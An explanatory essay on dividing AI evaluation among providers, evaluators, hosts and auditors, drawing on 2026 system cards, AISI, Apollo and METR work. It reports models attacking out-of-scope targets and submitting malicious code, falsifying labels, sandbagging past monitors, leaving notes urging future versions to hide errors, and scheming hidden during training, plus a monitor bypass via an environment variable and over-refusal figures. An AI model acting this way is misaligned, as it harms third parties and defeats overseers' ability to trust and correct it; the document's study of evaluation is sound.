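# Who should carry the burden of AI evaluation when the provider, evaluator, host and auditor are the same body or separate ones

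## What are the four roles in an AI evaluation, and what is the burden?

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, or a product built on one, to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave and what harm its use could cause. The methods range from fixed question sets with known answers to red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to try to make it misbehave. Companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test them before release and publish results in documents called system cards. Specialist firms, non-profit research groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test many of the same models. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

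Every AI evaluation involves four roles. The provider supplies the model, the evaluator designs the test and interprets the outcome, the host runs the computers, and the auditor checks that the others did what they say they did. A single company can fill all four roles, or several bodies can divide them. Most disputes about who should test AI are about which of these roles the same body may hold, and they are hard to follow when "testing" refers to all four.

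### Provider, evaluator, host, auditor

The provider is the company that develops the model and controls its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run it. It knows what went into training, how earlier versions behaved and which safeguards surround the released product. It can give evaluators versions that the public never sees. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a "helpful-only" version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, without the usual refusals. The provider can also withhold access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often Astra recognised that it was in a test, but could compare the rate only with that of the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the written-out reasoning of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

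The evaluator designs the tests, runs them or has them run, and interprets the results. It chooses the tasks, the scoring and usually the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. It can keep its tasks secret to prevent a provider from training a model to pass them. But it can do little without access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates design authority from infrastructure authority. An evaluator may have full control over the tests and still need someone else's computers to run them.

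Those computers belong to the host, which also runs the network and the test environment and keeps the logs. People tend to overlook this role because the provider or the evaluator usually fills it, but the host has considerable power. When OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra, it listed isolated test environments, limits on network access and tools, encryption of the weights, and monitors that can trigger a response and interrupt a risky run. A host can see each command the model ran, cut a test short, keep the model off the internet, or refuse to show anyone the record.

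The auditor checks whether evaluations and safety practices took place as claimed and meet a standard. It controls the least of the four and knows only what the others let it see, so its main power is to refuse approval. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a narrow version of this role, in a design for a funding agency that uses an AI system to help score applications. An independent auditor is entitled to verify that a particular assessment happened as the agency claims. It works from an attestation, a statement signed by hardware that a particular program ran on particular inputs, so it doesn't need to see the confidential model. The model in this design is used to assess applications and isn't being tested for danger, but the same division of roles applies to such tests. So does the complication that one company supplies both the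 weights and the machines, which makes it both provider and host.

### Evaluations, audits and the distance of the assessor

Suppose a company states that its model failed every attempt to break into a simulated hospital network. An evaluator would run the model against such a network and count how often it broke in. An auditor would ask whether the company tested the version it later released, whether it left out unfavourable runs, and whether the people who signed off had the power to refuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that standards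 are being met. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists similar audit questions, including whether controls and performance are as claimed, and whether someone with sufficient power, and no direct part in developing or operating the system, reviews it internally.

Evaluation and auditing overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that include new evaluations as well as checks of claims, and grade them into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence each level can support. An organisation can be an evaluator at one time and an auditor at another, though whether it should be is a separate question.

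Assessments also differ in how independent the assessor is from the company being assessed. In a first-party assessment, a company examines itself. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has a stake in the company's product, as a bank does when it tests a model it means to buy. A third-party assessor has neither tie. In 2024, NTIA found that internal assessment was more mature than independent assessment and gave assessors better access to the relevant material. It expected independent evaluations often to start from internal ones, but observed that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues note that third parties may be free of conflicts of interest but often lack the access they need to assess risk.

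In AI, the label "third party" can apply to organisations with quite different relationships to the provider. OpenAI uses it for four private red-teaming organisations and, in the same passage, describes longstanding relationships with such firms across several launches. Testers who know a company's safeguards find weak points faster, but that familiarity also puts these firms somewhere between contractors and strangers. From here on, "outside" means only that the assessor is a different organisation from the provider, however independent it is.

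### Four things called "the burden"

Saying that a company should "bear the burden" of evaluation can mean that it should do the work, pay for it, prove that its model is safe enough, or answer for harm and error. These duties can easily fall to different bodies.

The work is designing and running tests and interpreting their results. The cost includes computing as well as fees and salaries. OpenAI estimated that one measured portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. The body that does the work does not have to be the one that pays for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), on bodies that would assess AI systems independently of their providers, treats separating the payer from the evaluator as a distinct problem, alongside how to collect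 and distribute the money.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Apollo had three days to test Astra and saw low rates of misbehaviour in its scenarios. It also found signs in the model's reasoning that Astra recognised the test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. After a result like that, a provider that must prove safety needs better evidence, but if critics must prove danger, the release can go ahead. Providers usually try to meet their burden with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The burden can also be shared. Some participants at the workshop recorded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted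 providers to produce at least the baseline model of a system's risks, which outside evaluators would then validate, challenge or extend with their own information.

Liability covers tests that damage somebody's property and assurances that turn out to be false. Liability for false assurance can change the test itself, because it gives auditors good reason to make fewer judgements. One commenter told NTIA that if AI auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, their audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question.

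### One test, from request to report

OpenAI's 2026 tests of Astra's hacking ability show how the burdens can fall on different parties. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. To determine whether Astra qualified, OpenAI ran public and private benchmarks, had its own experts supervise longer attempts, and brought in Irregular, a security company that tests AI models.

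Irregular evaluated its part of the question with its own test suites. In the largest, FrontierCyber, a model must reach a verifiable goal against real, current software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no known path to success. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade. The tests ran in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, without public internet access. The report does not state whose computers ran the model or who paid for the exercise, so a reader can identify the evaluator but not the host or the payer.

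The burden of proof stayed with OpenAI. Irregular judged that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is what the Critical threshold concerns. OpenAI's own expert-supervised tests produced stronger evidence. In those tests, Astra built a working exploit chain against a browser in 29 hours, on a build that turned out to lack some production protections, and needed 12 more hours to adapt it to the official release. It also broke a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI then concluded that the model met the threshold. This was the stricter ruling, and someone who had read only Irregular's results could reasonably have doubted it, but OpenAI also had the authority to rule that the model did not meet the threshold.

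Part of the responsibility for possible harm fell to whichever company ran the tests. Astra found real, unpatched flaws in widely used products during both sets of tests. Irregular is disclosing the flaws from its suites to the parties concerned, and OpenAI took on the same duty for those from its own. The two companies also shared the reporting of Irregular's results, which OpenAI summarised in its system card and Irregular published under its own name, with matching totals.

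### Fifteen ways to divide four roles

The four roles can be divided among bodies in 15 ways, a total known as the fourth Bell number. One body can hold all four roles (1 way). Two bodies can split them three and one (4 ways) or two and two (3 ways). Among three bodies, one holds two roles and the others hold one each (6 ways). Four bodies can hold one role each (1 way).

Five of the 15 arrangements matter here, and the rest are of little practical interest. Often nobody has appointed an auditor, so the role falls to whoever keeps the logs, because nobody else can do it.

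In self-evaluation, the provider is also the evaluator, host and auditor, as OpenAI was for its internal cyber benchmarks. In the second arrangement, an outside evaluator works on the provider's machines and contributes tests and judgement, while the provider remains host and, by default, auditor. Embedded evaluation is a deeper form of this, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems, records and staff.

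An outside evaluator may instead use its own machines. AISI comes close to this when it tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. In one exercise, it put seven models through 122 runs on two ranges. AISI publishes under its own name, as with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and can do so after a model's release. On 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI's system card, it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, an evaluator can run the simulated network while the model runs on the provider's servers. The two then share the hosting, and each holds only part of the record.

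With a neutral host, the provider delivers the model and the evaluator delivers the tests to a third body that runs both and keeps the logs. The last grouping adds a separate auditor, so each role has its own organisation. The table shows who usually holds each asset, though contracts can assign any asset to a different body.

| Grouping | Weights | Tests | Logs | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
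| Self-evaluation | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Outside evaluator on the provider's machines | Provider | Evaluator, though the provider may be able to observe them | Provider | Evaluator, within the terms of its access |
| Outside evaluator on its own machines | Provider, unless it hands over a copy | Evaluator | Evaluator; the provider also has a record if it serves the model remotely | Evaluator, within the terms of its access |
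| Neutral host | Provider, with a protected copy at the host | Evaluator, with a copy at the host | Host | Evaluator, under an agreement among all three |
| All four separate | Provider, with a protected copy at the host | Evaluator, with a copy at the host | Host, open to the auditor | Evaluator for results, auditor for its opinion |

The least settled question is who has the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting evaluation.

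### Four yardsticks

We can compare these groupings on four criteria: incentives, security, independence and accountability. A grouping that does better on one can do worse on another.

Incentives are what each party stands to gain or lose from a particular result. A provider with a launch date has a reason to want a result that shows no problems, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Openness also affects incentives. An industry association warned NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments.

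Security requires keeping weights, test tasks and details of unpatched flaws from being stolen, and keeping a model under test from getting out of its environment and acting on real systems. Each additional body that holds a copy of the weights, tasks or flaw details is another place to defend.

Adan and colleagues give the strictest definition of independence. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods, interpret their results and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and institutions durable enough to keep doing so. An evaluator that publishes freely but loses its computing resources next year would not meet the durability requirement.

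Accountability is the extent to which people outside the arrangement can find out who made each decision, see the evidence for it and impose consequences if it was wrong. Astra's release provides some accountability. OpenAI says its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient, on the recommendation of its internal Safety Advisory Group. But the full report they relied on is confidential, partly because it contains details that could help attackers, and the public has a summary instead.

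## What can a company that tests its own model show, and what can it not?

A company that tests its own model can use material that nobody else has, whereas an outside evaluator would have to invent substitutes. To predict how Astra would behave as a coding assistant, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the next step of each. It also tested Astra's debugging on 41 faults that had come up in its own research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix.

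The company can also test during training. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own written-out reasoning grew as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) went on. An evaluator who gets a finished model shortly before launch can measure how much control it has but can't tell when that control appeared, which engineers need to know to reverse it. The company can also act on a result without asking anyone. After the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a cyber test, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests before it gave more staff access to them, and it paused internal work that did not meet its new controls. Since all of this happens in-house, no outsider needs a copy of the weights.

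These advantages help a company learn about its model, but they don't give it a reason to look hard for unfavorable results or require it to publish what it finds.

### How a finding can tilt without fraud

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and there are five reasonable set-ups for testing it, each with different tools, prompts and time limits. Each set-up has a 20% chance of revealing the capability, independently of the others. A company that runs all five has about a 67% chance of finding it (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% for a company that runs only one. Both companies can describe truthfully what they did. Suppose a third company runs all five but publishes only the one it considers most representative. All five reveal the capability only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), so this company almost always has at least one result to choose from that doesn't show the capability.

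It is generous to assume that the set-ups are independent, because those built by one team tend to fail together, having been made with the same tools and habits of thought. If they always succeeded or failed together, running five would give the same 20% chance of discovery as running one. A single set-up from a different team may therefore add more than several from the same team.

The company usually chooses the pass mark as well as the test. For biology, OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used for its most severe danger level, added three, and set provisional pass marks for the new ones after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the pass mark on all four current tests. OpenAI had sensible reasons for the change. For example, some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct in one retired test because the name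 of a software setting included "single_true". OpenAI also reported results from the retired tests one last time. Nothing here suggests manipulation, but when a company writes the tests, sets the pass marks and tests its own model, outsiders have trouble telling whether it changed the tests to improve them or to get a better result.

A test can also understate what a model can do because nobody has worked hard enough to get a good performance out of it. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and OpenAI says its own results are a lower bound on what its models can do. A team that would be relieved by a low score has little reason to keep improving its prompts. The blogger thezvi made this complaint in *Claude Opus 5*, a review of the system card for that Anthropic model, about research experiments in which the model had failed. In a 24-hour study that cost $10,000, the model had sat idle for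 eight hours. The blogger argued that any smart user would have stepped in or tried again, so the failures were little evidence of the model's limits. Readers can make this objection from the published description, but they need the model, the task and the budget to settle it.

Testing a model on too few runs has a similar effect. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, a rate of 0.17%. With 500 runs, an evaluator would have had a 43% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983⁵⁰⁰) and could then have accurately reported that it observed none.

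### What companies leave out of their reports

The broadest evidence on selective reporting comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They scored each report on each topic, giving a 0 for no evaluation, a 1 for a vague mention, a 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

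First-party reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between providers and countries, the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times as great for third-party evaluations, depending on the topic.

The gap in averages overstates the difference in candour. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party papers by searching for each topic and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas a developer's report could score zero on any topic it skipped. A paper about bias would be unlikely to average 2.64 if it lost points for leaving out carbon emissions. The scores also measure how much a report discloses, not how good the underlying test was. The study excluded joint evaluations with bodies such as AISI and Apollo because those evaluations cover other subjects, such as biological weapons, so it doesn't show how companies report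 on the most dangerous capabilities.

The trend over time is harder to explain away because it compares developers with their own earlier reports. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The average score for environmental cost fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022, when the sample had four models, to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, when it had eleven. The decline wasn't uniform, and the average for bias rose in the last quarter studied. But the companies had reported emissions before, so they can't have stopped only because they lacked a method.

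Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One said that companies don't report on the environment because it has become a touchy subject and they don't want to look bad. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but a company could act on any of them without falsifying a result.

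On some subjects the provider has to do at least part of the work, whoever checks it afterwards, because outsiders can't get all the information they need. Only 8% of the first-party reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties reported almost nothing about them because the facts are in the companies' own records. Reliable figures for energy use and cost also depend on companies disclosing them.

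### Three system cards from 2026

The Astra system card combines OpenAI's own findings with summaries of outside tests, so readers can sort its main claims by whether they support release and whether anyone else found the same.

| OpenAI's finding about Astra | Effect on the case for release | Outside evidence in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the Critical level for hacking | Weakens it | Partial support: Irregular saw large gains but no success against a fully hardened target |
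| Is harder to monitor through its written-out reasoning | Weakens it | Partial support: AISI found abilities that could help it evade monitors, but did not test evasion |
| Stays within its authorised scope | Strengthens it | Conflicting: AISI saw attacks outside the scope in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| Deceives users less than Sol does | Strengthens it | Same direction: Apollo saw far fewer false labels, but gave low rates little weight |
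| Is below the Critical level for biology | Strengthens it | Indirect: SecureBio saw record scores on two knowledge tests and no gain on two others |
| Is below the High level for AI self-improvement | Strengthens it | None |

OpenAI's test of whether a model stays within its permitted scope is a real case of the set-up shaping the finding. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of the secret "flag" that proves success in a nearby system the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI's launch announcement cited this test as evidence that Astra was its most aligned model, but gave the figures as 48% and 0%.

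AISI put Astra in a simulated hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside the test. Its methods included inventing identities to win the trust of open-source developers and submitting malicious code to their projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, the rate fell to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behavior. AISI later ranked Astra worse than earlier OpenAI models in this respect, while OpenAI's test ranked it better.

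Both results can be accurate, because the two set-ups tempt the model in different ways. But someone who saw only the company's test would have believed the problem was gone. OpenAI warns that its test, which used two planted services, is limited evidence about other tasks. Six days after launch, it also expanded the card's description of the limits of its alignment tests and recorded the change in a dated log.

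Another favourable result is that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulation built from employees' tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. To identify misbehaviour, OpenAI had a monitor judge the models' written-out reasoning. According to the same card, Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's and contains less incriminating information, so some of the difference may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

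Anthropic's cards also include both favourable and unfavourable judgements. *Section 4a*, a published summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin". Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. thezvi reports that Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5's alignment risk "very low" but higher than that of models released before Mythos Preview. Both statements about risk go somewhat against the company's interest, but they are Anthropic's overall judgements of its own products, and outsiders can't rerun them as they could a test.

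### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Each company accessed the other's models through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and each relaxed some safety filters so that the tests could run. The evaluator therefore designed the tests, while the provider still hosted the model.

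*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's side of the exercise, which tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. An automated auditor built on Claude did much of the testing, holding more than a thousand long conversations with the models in invented situations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, with the tested model's identity almost always hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning terrorist attacks, and usually did so when asked directly. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter the user. Although Anthropic competes with OpenAI, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 and o4-mini to be aligned as well as Anthropic's own models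 or better.

OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke made-up answers, they declined up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, while Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

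A rival company brings skilled staff and different ideas. OpenAI noted that some of Anthropic's tests, including those for whistleblowing, went beyond the areas OpenAI had prioritised. Bowman and colleagues thought that no single team could explore the full range of useful tests. Both observations fit the arithmetic above, in which a set-up helps most when it doesn't share the others' blind spots.

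However, a rival knows the model less well. When Anthropic tested GPT-4o and o3 with software designed for Claude, they made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. The software could not run OpenAI's flagship o3-pro, and Anthropic couldn't use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning. Some comparisons instead favored the rival's model. OpenAI had built one of its tests of conflicting instructions from attacks that worked on its own models, which gave Claude an advantage. Both companies warned against precise comparisons for reasons like these.

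A competitor's incentives also conflict. It gains customers if the other company looks careless, but it will hesitate to be harsh if that company is testing the competitor's models at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of misunderstandings. This is sensible, and it also lets each side ask for gentler wording, though neither report suggests that this happened. All the models were already on sale, so the findings could not affect a decision to release them, and by the time of publication OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising.

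### Do unflattering results answer the objection?

Defenders of self-evaluation can reply that companies publish results that make them look bad. The Astra card has several. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model did this covertly. OpenAI was not required to run this experiment, and the result casts some doubt on every low capability score in the card.

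Admissions like this deserve more trust than reassurances because a company has little to gain by inventing a weakness. OpenAI's statement that Astra is harder to monitor is therefore better evidence than its statement that Astra is below the High level for self-improvement, which rests entirely on OpenAI's own tests and threshold. The Critical rating for hacking is harder to judge, because it required OpenAI to add costly safeguards but also signaled to buyers that the model was exceptionally capable.

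A company that publishes a bad result about its own model can still decide how much weight to give it. When OpenAI explained why it released Astra despite finding it harder to monitor, it cited its own alignment tests, in which Astra respected restrictions more often than Sol did. A favourable result from one of the company's tests thus helped outweigh an unfavourable result from another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a seven-point summary for people who won't read the full card, includes the Critical rating and the loss of monitorability. It also reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope, but omits AISI's conflicting result.

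A good release decision doesn't show that the company's process for making such decisions is sound. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's process was breaking down.

Companies can also invite outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned autonomous actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, so readers could see whether an outside body accepted the company's reasoning.

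The reply fails mainly because outsiders don't know how many bad results the company found in total. Ten published bad results could be all of them or a tenth of them, and the public record would look the same. To tell the difference, an outsider would need a list of every test the company planned, written before anyone knew the results, and a way to check which ones it ran.

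## What changes when an outside evaluator works on the provider's terms?

Only the provider can supply such a list, and an outside evaluator also depends on the provider for access to the model, records of how the provider trained and used it, conversations with the people who built it, enough time, and permission to publish. A provider can weaken an evaluation by limiting any of these, without interfering with the evaluator's methods.

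METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, ran into several of these limits in the summer of 2026, when they went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

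METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also disclosed that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They had worried about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and this influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording even if the provider doesn't ask it to.

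Most outside evaluators get far less access than this. Future of Life Institute (2026) notes that they typically work through an API and can't examine a model's weights or internal activity. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, versions of a model saved during development, since GPT-4. It also says it lets outside teams apply their own methods. Those teams have design authority, but OpenAI still decides what they can see.

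### The conditions evaluators ask for

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms for their work. In 2025, Conrad Stosz and colleagues wrote the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Adan and colleagues point out that the standard is meant for outside evaluations of a developer's systems and imperfectly fits some of the other projects they studied.

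In 2026, the Forum endorsed embedded evaluation and outlined conditions for making it credible. Charnock and colleagues draw on these for their own minimum, which has four parts:

- The evaluator keeps full editorial control of its report.
- It discloses any conflicts of interest and manages them.
- It has no significant commercial ties to the developer it assesses.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on the result.

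An evaluator could meet all four conditions and still learn very little, because none of them concerns access. A public letter that evaluators issued in September 2026 called for independent control of findings, and also for broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton.

### What a test of the finished model misses

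Access to the finished model is not enough to detect some problems that begin in training. A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring used for reinforcement learning instead of doing the task. It can also learn to scheme, which means appearing to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else. Charnock and colleagues describe how scheming can increase during training and then become hidden, because the model stops writing the reasoning down or learns to phrase it innocently. An evaluator who tests only the final version may then find no sign of behaviour that was visible midway through training.

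Checkpoints let an evaluator follow how a model's behaviour changes during training. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

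The company's own checks can miss these problems. Anthropic reviews its training environments for incentives to seek power, but it says that it has not measured how well the review works and that some problematic environments got through. Its automated alignment tests also did not detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", an experimental model that tends to seek reward, yet the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

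Some of this access is easy to provide. A developer can serve checkpoints through an API, as it does with released models, and evaluators can test them while training continues, so the tests need not delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that early pilots could start with the developer running an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints. This keeps the weights and training methods private, but the developer is still the host, so the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran every test on the right checkpoints.

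Companies use their best models internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes long before release, and they may never release some of these models. A test arranged only because of a planned launch would not cover models that are never released. The danger also depends on what the models are permitted to do inside the company and who monitors them.

METR found a flaw in Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026, during the first embedded evaluation of a leading AI developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the label depended on an environment variable, a setting on the computer running the program. Anyone who changed that setting could route an agent's activity around the monitor. METR called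 the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw was in the software around the model, so even unlimited API access to the model would not have revealed it. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

A company could instead build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely. But the evaluator would have trouble verifying that the copy matched the original, and the company would have to update the copy whenever it changed its own tools or permissions.

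### Seven choices in an embedded evaluation

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded evaluation into seven questions, starting with what to examine. They would begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models, because outsiders can hardly judge any of these without working inside the company.

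Evaluators can gather information by testing systems directly, talking to staff and reading internal documents, and each source can expose errors in the others. Suppose a company states in an internal document that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions. Evaluators might find through their own tests that the company had tried only weak attacks, and might learn from an engineer that the monitor doesn't cover one of the products. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. They also want the company to grant further requests by default and give a specific reason for any refusal.

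The length and timing of a review also matter. A fixed period is easy to plan for, but it can end before the evaluators have followed up an unexpected finding. An open-ended review avoids this but may drag on. Reviews held whenever the company chooses are the easiest to arrange and give the weakest assurance, since the company may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Reviews triggered by an incident or a large jump in capability are better targeted, but the evaluators rely on the company to tell them when one has happened. Surprise visits make it harder for the company to prepare a flattering picture, though it is hard to vet staff and arrange access at short notice.

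Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to have a continuous presence at the company, because companies change their internal systems so often that a finding can soon be out of date. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps examiners on site at the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority, but a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. Long contact can also make evaluators sympathetic to their hosts, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the company should review the findings from time to time. The case for continuous presence is plausible, but it rests mainly on these comparisons and a few short pilots.

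The fifth question is which terms to agree in advance. Besides access and independence, these include legal protection for tests within the agreed scope and rules for handling confidential material. An evaluator that learns of a serious failure may have to produce its records in court, as happened with a consultant's report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. This risk can make a company reluctant to share any documents.

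The sixth question is what to publish. The options are to publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. A bare statement can do harm if readers take it to mean that the company passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

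Finally, a company may not act on a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues propose that a senior safety employee answer for the company's response and that unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body and, eventually, to government. METR's public account of its March pilot describes no such procedure. Anthropic still acted quickly on some serious findings, but the account doesn't indicate what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused.

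### The September pledges and the argument over editorial control

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

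Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an example of the contracts already in use, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

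Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

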